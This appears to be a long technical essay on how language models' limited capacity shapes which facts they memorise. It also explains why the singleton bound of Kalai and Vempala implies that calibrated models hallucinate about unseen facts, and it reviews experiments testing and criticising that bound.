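The right-hand column shows the effect of a simple remedy. Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token in front of every useful biography, much as a developer could put "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia paragraph. This cut the capacity loss at 100 exposures from 20-fold to 2-fold, and at 300 exposures the models did as well as those trained for 100 exposures on clean text. The models learned to prioritize the facts after the token through training alone, without being given its meaning.

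At 2 bits per parameter, the laptop model with 4 billion parameters would hold 1 gigabyte of knowledge. At 0.05 bits per parameter, it would hold 25 megabytes, or 250 megabytes with marked sources. The buyer can't change the amount, because it depends on how the developer prepared the training text.

Not all low-value text does such damage. When the other seven eighths repeatedly described only 1,000 people, this caused no loss of useful facts. The harmful junk was also an extreme case, because it had exactly the same form as the useful text but contained nothing a model could learn. Real web pages look different from biographies and contain plenty to learn.

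### Competition with patterns

Pretraining lowers the average loss over the whole text, so the value of a stored bit is how much it reduces that average. Suppose a birthday comes up once in 100 million tokens. Storing it takes 8.5 bits and reduces the loss by 8.5 bits each time it comes up, so each stored bit reduces the average loss by one hundred-millionth of a bit per token. In general, the value of a bit used to store an arbitrary fact equals the frequency of the fact.

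Storing a pattern can reduce loss far more per bit than storing a rare fact. For example, a spelling regularity might take 1,000 bits to store, apply once in every 100 tokens and save half a bit each time. Each stored bit would then save 0.5/(100 × 1,000), or 5 millionths of a bit per token, which is 500 times as much as for the birthday. If a network doesn't have enough capacity for both, it reaches a lower loss by learning the spelling regularity and leaving out the birthday.

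Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, tested this with biographies mixed into real web text. They trained models with 70 million parameters on 32 billion tokens and varied the share that came from biographies of 320,000 invented people. When this share was between 10% and 25%, the models completed almost none of the facts. Accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30%. With 410 million parameters and 1.28 million people, accuracy was near zero up to a share of 30% and reached 80% at a share of 40%. Accuracy also jumped with model size. At a fixed share, small models learned almost nothing, but accuracy rose sharply to over 60% beyond a certain size.

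In principle, the small models had enough capacity for all 320,000 biographies, but the web text took it up. At the laboratory rate of 2 bits per parameter, 70 million parameters could hold 140 million bits. The biographies need less than 20 million if their facts carry about as many bits as Allen-Zhu and Li's.

Gu and colleagues compare training to packing a knapsack of limited size with the most valuable items. A simplified version of their argument gives the condition for the jump. Let r be the biographies' share of the training tokens and T the number of tokens in one pass through them. Each fact then appears with frequency r/T, which is also the value of a bit spent on it. Let g(M) be the reduction in web-text loss from one more bit of capacity, once a model has already spent its whole capacity M on web text. The biographies are worth learning only if

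r/T > (1 − r) × g(M).

The more a model has already learned about web text, the less it gains from another bit, so g(M) falls as M grows. A large enough model therefore satisfies the condition even when r is small. All the biographies are equally frequent, so they become worth learning at the same point, which is why accuracy jumps.

The condition doesn't include training length. To test whether longer training helps, Gu and colleagues kept the biographies' share at 20% and trained the 70-million-parameter model 16 times as long and the 410-million-parameter model 4 times as long. Accuracy stayed near zero. The paper reports about 200 exposures per biography for the smaller model and 3,000 for the larger, but its dataset sizes and training lengths imply the reverse. Either way, hundreds or thousands of exposures did not raise accuracy much above zero, although 100 exposures are enough to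 store 1 bit per parameter when training on clean text.

In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, by contrast, extra exposures made up for most of the loss. The difference is probably that their junk data contained nothing to learn, so it slowed learning without competing with the useful facts for capacity, while web text always contains more patterns to learn.

Exposure counts from clean experiments therefore don't carry over to real pretraining, where a fact's frequency relative to everything else matters more. By Gu and colleagues' figures, the 70-million-parameter model began to learn biographies that appeared about once in 110 million tokens. The 410-million-parameter model, about six times larger, learned biographies about three times as rare, at once in 320 million tokens. A fact that rare would still appear about 31,000 times in a training run of 10 trillion tokens. Models with billions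 of parameters can learn rarer facts, but Gu and colleagues found the same kind of jump at 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

Theory supports the same order of priority. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan et al., 2025) analyses training as data compression. Its Syntax-Knowledge model of text builds on Zipf's law (a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank) and Heaps' law (new words keep appearing as a text grows, but ever more slowly). *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo et al., 2026) cites this work to explain why limited capacity can favour frequent knowledge over rare facts.

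Xu and colleagues also tested the competition between rules and facts directly. They trained networks with 0.66 to 18.4 million parameters on arbitrary facts and on facts that follow from rules, such as that a father's mother is a grandmother. They kept the number of training examples of each kind fixed and raised the number of rules from 16 to 6,400. They measured error on the arbitrary facts by counting the false completions that were at least as probable under the model as its least probable true fact. Among models of the same size, those trained on 6,400 rules generally made more of these errors, but larger models could learn both the rules and the arbitrary facts.

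### Where the cut-off falls

To illustrate how far down a frequency-ranked list of facts a model learns, suppose that a training text contains a million arbitrary facts of 10 bits each, and that their frequencies follow Zipf's law. The most common fact appears a million times, the fact at rank k appears 1,000,000/k times, and the last appears once. The text mentions facts about 14.4 million times in total.

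A model with a memory budget of 1 million bits for these facts can store 100,000 of them. It does best by storing the most frequent ones, so the cut-off falls at rank 100,000, where facts appear 10 times. The budget doubles with each further row of the table.

| Memory budget | Facts stored | Mentions of the rarest stored fact | Share of all mentions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million bits | 100,000 | 10 | 84% |
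| 2 million bits | 200,000 | 5 | 89% |
| 4 million bits | 400,000 | 2 or 3 | 94% |
| 8 million bits | 800,000 | 1 | 98% |

If the budget grows in proportion to the number of parameters, doubling the parameters doubles the number of stored facts and halves the frequency at the cut-off. The first doubling raises accuracy from 10% to 20% on a test that draws facts from the whole list with equal probability, but only from 84% to 89% if people ask about facts as often as the text mentions them.

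The budget need not grow in proportion, however. Suppose that common patterns take up the first 3 million bits because they are more useful than nearly all of the facts. A model with 3 million bits would then store almost none of the list. One with 4 million would store 100,000 facts, and doubling its parameters, to reach 8 million bits, would raise that fivefold to 500,000. In real text, the patterns don't run out at a fixed point, and a larger model also uses part of its extra capacity for subtler ones. The gain should therefore be smaller than fivefold, but it can still be more than twofold.

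What a model stores depends on how hard the facts are as well as how frequent. When Lu and colleagues trained a model on two kinds of company facts at once, the more frequent kind crowded out the rarer. But when both were equally frequent, the model stored more of the harder kind and less of the easier kind than two separate models of half the size, each trained on one kind. A model can also fail to retrieve facts it has stored. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) cites work by Yin and colleagues on "knowledge overshadowing", in which frequent knowledge suppresses the retrieval of related rare facts. A model may therefore fail on some facts above the cut-off.

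### Why rare facts still matter for accuracy

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2020) argues that accuracy can require memorisation, which researchers often treat as a flaw because a model that depends heavily on its particular training examples may do badly on new ones. According to Xu and colleagues' summary, Feldman shows that near-optimal prediction can require memorising rarely observed labels if the data consist of many small groups with a long tail of rare ones.

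The list of a million facts shows why. Half of the facts, those from rank 500,000 down, appear fewer than two times each. Leaving out any one of them makes no noticeable difference, but together they account for almost 5% of all mentions, and no pattern predicts them. A model that ignored every fact it had seen only once would miss most of that 5%, however well it had learned everything else.

This argument explains why a developer can't simply treat rare facts as noise, but the model still has no extra capacity to store them. A model with the 1-million-bit capacity minimises its errors by leaving them out. Storing a fact mentioned once would not reduce its errors if it had to drop a fact mentioned 20 times.

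### Knowing more by reading less

Models do worse in actual training than the example has assumed so far, where a model with too little room stores the facts above the cut-off perfectly and ignores the rest. In *Cram Less to Fit More*, Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) found that once the facts in the training data contain more information than a model can hold, the model answers fewer of them correctly than its capacity would allow. The shortfall is larger when the facts' frequencies are uneven, as under Zipf's law. One way a model could lose accuracy like this is by storing half of every fact instead of storing half the facts completely.

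*Cram Less to Fit More* proposes removing some facts from the training data. Its selection method uses only the training loss, so it needs no outside judgement of which facts matter. The method limits the number of facts and makes their frequencies more even. The paper's lay summary describes this as skipping facts that take up space but can't be learned, and giving more weight to rarer facts that the model can learn. On partly synthetic data with facts that can't be compressed, this raised accuracy to the capacity limit.

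Ye and colleagues then trained a 110-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch on Wikipedia text with the facts annotated. With pruning, it memorised 1.3 times as many entity facts as with standard training, matching a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the full text.

Standard training also uses the larger model's capacity inefficiently. Without pruning, the larger model learned only about 30% more facts than the smaller one, despite having about 12 times as many parameters. The linear scaling seen in laboratory experiments would predict about 12 times as many facts. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of too few exposures from that of competition with the rest of the text. A model's size sets an upper limit on its factual knowledge, but the amount it actually holds can be far lower.

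Gu and colleagues used a similar approach, keeping only a random subset of the biographies while leaving their total share of the training text unchanged. Keeping a quarter of the people, for example, makes each of them appear four times as often, which can lift them over the threshold. Rewriting the facts more compactly has the same effect, because more mentions fit into the same number of tokens. Both methods helped models memorise significantly more biographies, including real ones from Wikipedia, without harming their general abilities. With subsampling, however, the model never sees the people left out.

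## Why must a calibrated model err on facts it has seen only once?

A model with unlimited memory could keep every fact in its training text, but it still wouldn't know the facts the text leaves out. Kalai and Vempala proved that if such a model is text-calibrated, it must state falsehoods about arbitrary facts at a rate close to the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once.

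The falsehoods concern facts that the model has never seen. The model need not err on the singletons themselves, since with enough memory it can store a fact it has seen once. Nobody can count the unseen facts directly, but the number of singletons gives a good estimate of how often they come up.

### Estimating what a sample has missed

Suppose that a training text mentions birthdays ten times: Ada's four times, Ben's and Cleo's twice each, and Dev's and Elif's once each. The probability that the next draw is something the sample doesn't contain, in this case a new person's birthday, is called the missing mass. Alan Turing estimated it as the share of examples that appear exactly once, a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Here that is two out of ten, or 20%.

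The mentions come in random order, so each of the ten was equally likely to come last. Dev's or Elif's mention would have been new if it had come last, because the other nine don't include that person. A mention of Ada would not have been new, because three others would have come before it. The chance that the last mention was new was therefore two in ten. This calculation is for a mention that follows nine others, not ten, but the difference is small. On average, the estimate is never too low, and it is too high by at most 1/n for a sample of n examples.

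The estimate is easy to check when the true probabilities are known. Suppose a text contains 1,000 mentions, and each is equally likely to name any of 1,000 people. The text misses any given person with probability 0.999^1000, or 36.8%, so the missing mass is about 36.8%. The expected number of people mentioned exactly once is 368, which is 36.8% of the mentions.

The estimate also works when some people come up far more often than others, even if the frequencies are unknown. Kalai and colleagues use a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that holds for any distribution. In at least 99% of cases, the estimate is within about 6 percentage points of the missing mass with 10,000 examples, and within 0.06 points with 100 million.

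The singleton rate is a share of examples, not of facts. Two of the five people in the sample (40%) appear only once, but they account for two of the ten mentions, so the rate is 20%.

Kalai and Vempala give two reasons why singletons persist even in a text as large as the web. First, developers remove duplicate pages from the training data. Second, in many collections where a few items are very common and most are rare, the share of items that appear once stays about the same as the collection grows. The minutes of a public meeting, for example, may record many unremarkable facts that no other page mentions.

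### Why calibration turns gaps into falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala consider a model that writes short texts without a prompt. Each text contains at most one arbitrary claim, such as who ate what for lunch, when, where and why. The hallucination rate is the share of the model's texts that contain a false claim.

Suppose the missing mass is 20%, meaning that a fifth of the claims in new, real text are absent from the training data. About a fifth of a calibrated model's output must also be unseen claims. The model can't distinguish true unseen claims from false ones, so it spreads this fifth over both alike. If 999 out of every 1,000 unseen claims are false, then 19.98% of its output is false.

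If the model avoided errors by repeating only facts from its training data, those facts would make up all of its output but only 80% of real text. On average, each would be 1.25 times as likely as it is in real text, so the model would no longer be calibrated.

Calibration also leaves the model a little room to avoid errors. It compares the model with real text in groups, each containing all the claims to which the model gives the same probability. Only a group's total has to be right, so if a group mixes seen facts with unseen claims, the model could move some probability from the unseen claims to the seen facts. Kalai and Vempala prove that this barely changes the result, because unseen claims vastly outnumber seen facts.

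The proof relies on changing the order of events. In reality, the facts come first and the training text reports some of them. The probabilities are the same if the training text is drawn first, the model is trained on it, and only then a lottery decides which of the unseen claims are true. In this order, the model clearly can't favour the true claims, because they are chosen only after it is trained.

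With a probability of at least 99%, the result is

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n.

The miscalibration term measures how far the model's output is from matching real text, group by group. It is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. The next term allows for unseen claims that happen to be true, and for the subtler way out. The last one covers the error in Turing's estimate. (The paper's commentary on this formula mentions 60 and 6 instead of 300 and 7, but the general theorem gives 300 and, rounded up, 7.)

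For lunches, the last two terms are small. Suppose half of a million lunch reports are singletons, and there are a million false reports for each true one. A calibrated model must then hallucinate in at least 50% − 0.03% − 0.7%, or about 49.3%, of its lunch reports.

For birthdays, the formula is much weaker. Each person has one true date and 364 false ones, so the third term is 300/364, or 82 percentage points. A singleton rate of 20% would then give no lower bound. The constant of 300 comes from the method of proof. The average reduction in the bound is at most twice the ratio of facts to falsehoods, or about half a point here. To turn this average into a 99% guarantee, Kalai and Vempala use Markov's inequality, a very general rule that multiplies the reduction by 150 in this case.

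### What the theorem assumes

Kalai and Vempala assume that the training text contains no errors and that the world doesn't change. Both assumptions make it easier for the model to avoid falsehoods, so relaxing them should lead to more. Kalai and Vempala also assume that false claims far outnumber true ones.

The most important assumption is that, given the training text, every unseen claim is equally likely to be true. This fails for someone who eats the same lunch at the same place every day, because a model can predict the next lunch from the earlier ones. A milder version of the theorem allows some unseen claims to be up to r times as likely as the average, but multiplies the third term by r. If people's lunches are very predictable, r is so large that the theorem no longer gives a useful lower bound. This is reasonable, because a model that learns such habits may well hallucinate less.

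The theorem assumes that each text contains one claim. Real documents contain many facts, which could raise or lower the hallucination rate. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that the rate might fall below the theorem's lower bound.

The theorem defines calibration over claims rather than individual words, a distinction that matters because a model can be calibrated word by word and still rarely hallucinate. Trigram models, which were standard in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the two before it and are naturally calibrated at that level. They rarely hallucinated because most of their output was gibberish, which isn't plausible enough to count. A modern model writes fluent sentences, so its claims are believable even when it is uncertain. Calibration over claims is hard to measure, however, because the same claim can be worded in so many ways.

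No general lower bound on hallucination can be much higher than the singleton rate, because Kalai and Vempala construct a nearly calibrated program that hallucinates no more often than that. The program memorises its training data. If the singleton rate is 20%, it writes a random unseen claim 20% of the time and a random fact from the training data otherwise, so it hallucinates at most 20% of the time. It would still be useless as a language model, since it mentions a celebrity no more often than a stranger.

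The theorem also applies separately to each type of fact. Lunch reports have a high singleton rate, but scientific articles probably don't, because even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs, on their institutions' web pages and in several indexes. There is therefore no statistical reason for models to invent references, although they are notorious for it. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, since a network has to store much more than article titles. A model may then fabricate a reference that its training text contained many times.

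### Telling true from false and writing the truth

In a later preprint, Kalai and colleagues derive a more general bound that also covers prompts and the answer "I don't know". They start from a different task, which they call Is-It-Valid, where a program has to decide whether a statement is valid. Half of the test statements come from real text, which they again assume to be free of errors, and the other half are drawn at random from all plausible errors. Random guessing gets half of the statements wrong on average.

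Any language model can do this task. It accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above a fixed cut-off and rejects it otherwise. The cut-off is 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Let err_iiv be the share of test statements that the model misclassifies in this way, and err the share of errors in the text that it writes. Then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at the cut-off. It is the difference between the share of the model's own output that scores above the cut-off and the share of real text that does.

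To prove this, Kalai and colleagues treat the two kinds of misclassification separately. One kind is accepting an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model accepts an error only if it generates that error with probability above 1/|E|, which is twice that share. Together, the accepted errors therefore make up at least twice as large a share of the model's output as of the test.

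The model may also reject real text. Suppose that 30% of real text scores below the cut-off. Real text is half of the test, so this adds 15 percentage points to err_iiv, which doubling turns back into 30. If the model is calibrated, 30% of its own output also scores below the cut-off. Very little of that output can be valid, because there are only |V| valid statements and each one below the cut-off has a probability of at most 1/|E|, for a total of at most |V|/|E|. The rest of the 30% is false. If the model is miscalibrated, the share of its output below the cut-off may differ from 30% by up to δ, so the formula subtracts δ.

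For a single person whose birthday the model has never seen, the bound is almost exact. The model gives each of the 365 possible statements, one valid and 364 false, a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so it classifies all of them as errors. It misclassifies only the valid statement, which carries half the weight in err_iiv, so err_iiv is one half. No statement scores above the cut-off, so δ is zero, and the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

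The inequality holds for any model and any reason why valid statements are hard to recognise, such as missing data or encryption. If a model can't break a code, it can't tell the right decryption of a message from the wrong ones, so a calibrated model that answers must also produce wrong ones.

The inequality concerns only the probabilities of complete statements, so it would apply even to a program that produced a whole page at once. Some researchers blame hallucinations on the way models write, one word at a time, because a model may start a sentence such as "Adam Kalai was born on" and then have no true way to finish it. This may add errors in practice.

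### Why pretraining keeps a model calibrated

Predicting text well doesn't by itself force a model to hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala illustrate this with a model that writes only the word "yay" 99% of the time and behaves like an ordinary model the rest of the time. It hallucinates in less than 1% of its texts. Every real text becomes at most 100 times less probable than under the ordinary model, so the loss rises by at most log2 100, or about 6.6 bits per text, which is small for a long document that may contain thousands of bits.

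Training wouldn't leave a model in this state, however, because making "yay" less likely would reduce the loss. Kalai and colleagues use the same kind of reasoning to explain why δ should be small. Take all statements above the cut-off, multiply their probabilities by a number s, and rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. If the model puts a share a of its output above the cut-off, and a share b of real text lies there, the average loss changes by

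ln(s × a + 1 − a) − b × ln s.

At s = 1, where nothing has changed yet, the slope of this expression is a − b, whose absolute value is δ. If δ isn't zero, a small change in s in the right direction reduces the loss, so the model hasn't reached a minimum.

For example, if a model puts 90% of its output above the cut-off but only 80% of real text lies there, the best choice is s = 4/9. This lowers the model's share to 80% and reduces its average log loss by about 0.064 bits per text.

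A real network has no single parameter that sets s, so the argument requires that the network is flexible enough to approximate this rescaling and that training finds such improvements. Kalai and colleagues don't prove that actual networks meet either requirement, but both are modest, since even a model that has learned nothing can be calibrated. Anyone with access to a model's probabilities can estimate δ by comparing a sample of real text with a sample of the model's output.

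### The bound for birthdays

To apply the inequality to arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues imagine a set of questions, each with one correct answer. Chance picks each answer from a list of possible ones, independently of the others, so the answer to one question contains no information about any other. The training text consists of N examples of a question with a response, which is either the correct answer or "I don't know". The singleton rate sr is the number of questions that the text answers exactly once, divided by N. For any training method, with a probability of at least 99%,

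err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. This is Theorem 2 in the preprint and Theorem 3 in the version that *Nature* published in April 2026.

The proof uses the same change of order as before. The model learns nothing from its training about questions that the text never answers, so one can imagine that chance picks their answers only after training. Suppose that the model, used as a classifier, accepts k of the 365 possible dates for someone it has never seen. The right date is equally likely to be any of the 365. The chance that the model rejects it is (365 − k)/365, and the share of wrong dates it accepts is k/365 on average. Each of these counts for half of the test, so the misclassification rate is

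½ × [(365 − k)/365 + k/365] = ½.

The model cannot classify statements about unseen people better than chance, so its error rate on them is one half. The bound doubles this rate, which gives 1, so every unseen question counts in full towards the bound. The missing mass is the total probability of the questions that the training text never answers, and the singleton rate estimates it.

The remaining terms are corrections. The "2" in 2/min|E| stands for the two valid responses to each question, the correct answer and "I don't know". The term with N allows for chance, since the sample may give a poor estimate of the missing mass or the model may guess unusually well. Because the answers are independent, these chance effects average out over many people. This is why the theorem works for birthdays, where Kalai and Vempala's formula does not. The third term of their formula lowered the bound by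 82 points, while 2/364 lowers it by about half a point.

With a singleton rate of 20% and N = 100 million, the floor for a perfectly calibrated model is

0.20 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 × 18.42)/10,000 = 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 = 0.18.

The model must therefore give a wrong date for at least about 18% of the questions. Kalai and colleagues also describe a training method that comes close to this. It memorises every answer in the training text. For other questions, it says "I don't know" as often as real text does and otherwise names a random date. With a probability of at least 99%, this perfectly calibrated model has an error rate of at most

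sr − sr/(max|E| + 1) + 13/√N,

where max|E| is the largest number of wrong answers to any question. The table gives both bounds for a singleton rate of 20%.

| Training examples (N) | Every calibrated model errs on at least | The memorising method errs on at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | no bound | 32.9% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

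With 10,000 examples, the term for bad luck is 90 percentage points, so the formula gives a negative number, but a calibrated model still can't be expected to get all the birthdays right. Its error rate, averaged over all the ways the unseen birthdays could have turned out, is at least the missing mass minus half a point. The correction for bad luck is large because the formula's guarantee has to hold in 99% of individual cases.

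The 18% is an average that weights each question by how often it comes up in the training text. Many of these questions are about famous people, and the model can answer all of those correctly. Its errors are concentrated on people who don't appear in the training text, and when it gives a date for one of them, the date is almost always wrong. Users who ask mainly about obscure people would therefore see a much higher error rate.

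The floor also depends on how often people admit ignorance in the training text. Examples with the response "I don't know" count towards N but never as singletons. If people gave this response to half of the questions, the singleton rate could not exceed 50%, and a calibrated model would have to reproduce dates only for the half that people answered. Ordinary text contains few such admissions, because people seldom write about a stranger's birthday just to say they don't know it.

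### Where model size comes in

Neither theorem includes the number of parameters, so the floor of 18% is the same for a model with a million parameters, a model with a trillion, and even a program with unlimited memory. The floor depends on what the training text leaves out, and training a larger network on the same text does not supply the missing information. In OpenAI's web article, Kalai and colleagues similarly expect that accuracy will never reach 100% at any model size, because some questions have no answer that a model could find.

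A model's size does affect how close it can get to the floor. The memorising method has to store every answer in the training text, including the singletons. With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, there are 20 million singletons, and their dates alone take about 170 million bits. A real network also learns very little from seeing a fact once, as the experiments on storage showed. Most networks would therefore lack many of the facts that the method stores, and small networks would lack more than large ones.

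Turing's counting argument also applies to a model that doesn't retain every fact it has seen. Suppose a model retains a person's birthday only if it has seen it at least twice. If we set aside one of Ben's two mentions in the sample of ten, only one is left, so the model wouldn't have his birthday. The same is true for Ben's other mention and both of Cleo's, which makes four out of ten. The estimated chance that the next mention is of someone with exactly one earlier mention is therefore 40%. The chance that it is of someone new is an estimated 20%, so the model would lack the answer 60% of the time. If it stayed calibrated and always gave a date, it would be wrong in nearly all of these cases. A large model that retained every birthday it had seen would be wrong only about 20% of the time.

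Kalai and colleagues account for a model's own limitations with a separate term, opt(G). G is the set of all classifiers that one can get from a given type of network by choosing its parameters and a cut-off. The term opt(G) is the lowest misclassification rate that any of them achieves. Even the best setting of the parameters can't do better, so

err ≥ 2 × opt(G) − max|V|/min|E| − δ,

where max|V| is the largest number of valid responses to any question.

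The singleton bound and the opt(G) bound have different causes. If a network is large enough, some setting of its parameters would happen to give everyone's correct birthday, even for people the training text never mentions, so opt(G) is zero. The singleton bound still applies because training has no way of finding that setting. For a network too small to represent all the facts, opt(G) is above zero even if the training text repeats each fact a thousand times.

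The preprint illustrates opt(G) with a trigram model completing two sentences. "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" should end with "his mind". A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, which are "out of" in both cases, so it assigns the same probabilities to the next word after either opening. If it writes "her mind" with probability q and "his mind" otherwise, it is wrong with probability 1 − q after the first opening and q after the second. If both openings are equally common, it is wrong half the time, whatever q is.

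The inequality with |V|/|E| gives no useful bound here, because there is only one wrong ending for each right one. For questions with exactly one valid response, Kalai and colleagues therefore prove a sharper version,

err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt(G),

where C is the smallest number of possible responses to any question. With two endings, and a trigram classifier that can do no better than a coin, this gives 2 × ½ × ½, or exactly one half. It doesn't contain δ, so the errors occur whether or not the model is calibrated. But it also doesn't allow the model to say "I don't know".

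More training text wouldn't help the trigram model, but a design that uses more of the preceding words would, because its predictions could depend on whether the sentence began with "She" or "He". Kalai and colleagues explain the miscounted Ds in DEEPSEEK the same way, since a language model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens instead of single letters.

A trigram model fails because of its design, so the example doesn't show how large opt(G) is for a transformer with a given number of parameters. The singleton bound doesn't give that number either. Any claim that small models must fabricate more therefore needs a separate argument about memory.

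### A model that abstains

Both papers limit the result to text-calibrated models, which in practice means base models. Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, and Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates. It combines a calculator with a database of answers to a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else.

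The formula shows why the bound does not require such a system to make errors. Suppose a model can correctly answer 80% of birthday questions and the other 20% never appeared in its training text. That text always gives a date, but the model outputs "I don't know" whenever it lacks the answer. All of its output scores above the cut-off, because it assigns each response a probability of 1. Only 80% of real text does, because the model assigns zero probability to the dates that follow the other questions. The miscalibration δ is therefore 20 percentage points. Subtracting δ from a singleton rate of 20% leaves zero, and the model makes no errors.

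Pretraining would discourage this behaviour. Where the model predicts "I don't know", the training text has a date, and giving that date almost no probability adds a great deal to the loss. A model that guesses at random, giving each of the 365 dates equal probability, has a loss of only 8.5 bits. The guessing model therefore predicts the text better, although it is wrong about almost every unseen birthday.

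The abstaining model loses only text calibration and can still be behaviourally calibrated. A developer who wants a model to abstain has to add this behaviour after pretraining, or train the model from the start on text whose writers admit ignorance much more often than people normally do.

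## Does the singleton bound describe trained models, and what do its critics say?

The singleton bound implies that a calibrated model writes more falsehoods when more of its training examples contain a fact that appears only once. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this on models whose training data they could control. Hallucination rose with the singleton rate, but the size of the effect varied too much between models to predict hallucination from the rate.

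### Films and bigrams

The simplest models tested were bigram models, which choose each item in a sequence by looking only at the item before it. The training data were records from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. A bigram model hallucinates by combining parts of different records. After the genre "western", for example, it may give the year of any western in its training data.

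To vary the singleton rate, Miao and Kearns changed the shape of a Pareto distribution, in which most values are small and a few are very large. They copied each record a random number of times drawn from this distribution, then sampled 10,000 records from the copies. Each trained model generated 10,000 records, and they counted any that were not on the full list of true records as hallucinations.

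As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. This is compatible with the theorem, which subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate. At a singleton rate of 100%, the theorem implies that the models were miscalibrated by at least about 50 percentage points, and miscalibration did grow with the singleton rate. Still, a forecast based on the singleton rate alone would have been about twice the observed hallucination rate.

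Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, repeated the experiment with invented biographies from the same project and found that the link almost disappeared in models that took at least three preceding items into account. These models rarely wrote anything that was not in their training data, so they hardly hallucinated. This is also consistent with the theorem, because a model that only repeats its training data is badly miscalibrated if the data leave much out.

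Miao and Kearns considered treating the bound as an equation and estimating how much each term contributes, but they reported only the direction of each effect because the coefficients varied so much with model type, capacity and data.

### Repeating a few examples

They then fine-tuned four language models with fewer than a billion parameters each (T5-small, T5-large, GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large) on samples of 10,000 invented biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. They measured hallucination in text that the models wrote freely and, separately, how often the models incorrectly completed prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is". With fewer singletons, the models learned faster, hallucinated less and completed more prompts correctly.

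Miao and Kearns gave some training examples extra weight to change miscalibration while keeping the singleton rate fixed. In the bigram models, counting 312 of 5,000 records one extra time cut hallucination by half in some cases. Counting every record twice had no effect, because the proportions stayed the same. They trained T5-small normally for two thirds of the run, on data with a singleton rate of about 28%, and then repeated 5% of the examples ten times. Miscalibration rose and hallucination fell by about 40%, as the model shifted probability from uncertain claims to facts it had already seen.

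The timing of the repetition mattered, however. Late repetition reduced hallucination in both T5 models but increased it in both GPT-2 models. Early repetition reduced it by 8 to 10% in the GPT-2 models and made no difference in the T5 models. Repetition at both stages helped none of them. Miao and Kearns suspect the cause is that T5 reads its input in both directions and GPT-2 only from left to right. The theorem can't explain the difference, because miscalibration lowers the minimum rate of hallucination but a model's actual rate need not fall with it.

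The 40% reduction also applies only to free writing. On prompts, T5-small's error rate stayed about where it was before the repetition, whereas ordinary training would have kept lowering it slowly. Miao and Kearns warn that a model trained on repeated facts may bring them up too often. They compare it to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Anthropic's model that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified one of its internal features. Even so, their result is a reason to question the standard practice of removing all duplicates from training data.

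Outside such experiments, nobody knows the true distribution of text, so nobody can calculate the theorem's miscalibration term exactly. Miao and Kearns therefore derive a second bound, which compares the model with its training sample instead. This bound fails for some models. A program that copies random training examples matches the sample perfectly, so its measured miscalibration is zero and the bound requires it to hallucinate at about the singleton rate, yet it writes only true statements. The proof goes wrong because it treats the groups of statements as fixed before the sample was drawn, although they depend on a model trained on that sample. Comparing the model with fresh text would avoid the problem. The error doesn't affect the miscalibration figures in the experiments, which use the original definition.

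Kalai and colleagues write that follow-up work "largely corroborates" their bound. This support is less independent than it looks, because Miao and Kearns's paper lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", which match Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala.

### Larger models and new materials

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) used larger models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemma 3 12B. The researchers controlled the singleton rate only in the fine-tuning data, so the experiment doesn't show how many singletons the pretraining data contained. In the main task, the model received a list of chemical elements, some desired properties and an anonymised crystal structure, and had to name the material.

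A singleton in this experiment is a combination of elements that occurs in only one training example. This is looser than the theorem's definition. Water and hydrogen peroxide contain the same two elements, so if both were in the data, neither would count as a singleton, even if each appeared only once.

Uzunoglu and colleagues were mainly interested in discoveries, which they define as correct answers absent from the training data. Discoveries and hallucinations both come from the model's unseen answers. With 16 attempts per material, gpt-oss-20b found 21.3% of the test materials when the training data contained no singletons and 27.8% when it contained only singletons. The table shows how the model's unseen answers changed as the singleton rate rose.

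| Materials in the test | All unseen answers | Discoveries | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | Rose | None, by definition | Rose |
| Held out from the same database snapshot | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Added to the database later | Stayed at 98–99% | Rose | Fell |

The first two rows agree with the bound, but in the last row hallucination moved the other way. The bound applies to the distribution that the training data came from, and the later materials contained a noticeably different mix of elements. Almost every answer about these materials was already unseen, so extra singletons could hardly add more unseen answers. Instead, the extra singletons made more of the unseen answers correct.

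### Wording, errors, prompts and related facts

The theorem's other assumptions are also unrealistic. Kalai and colleagues usually reply that dropping them should increase errors, but this reply is more convincing for some assumptions than for others.

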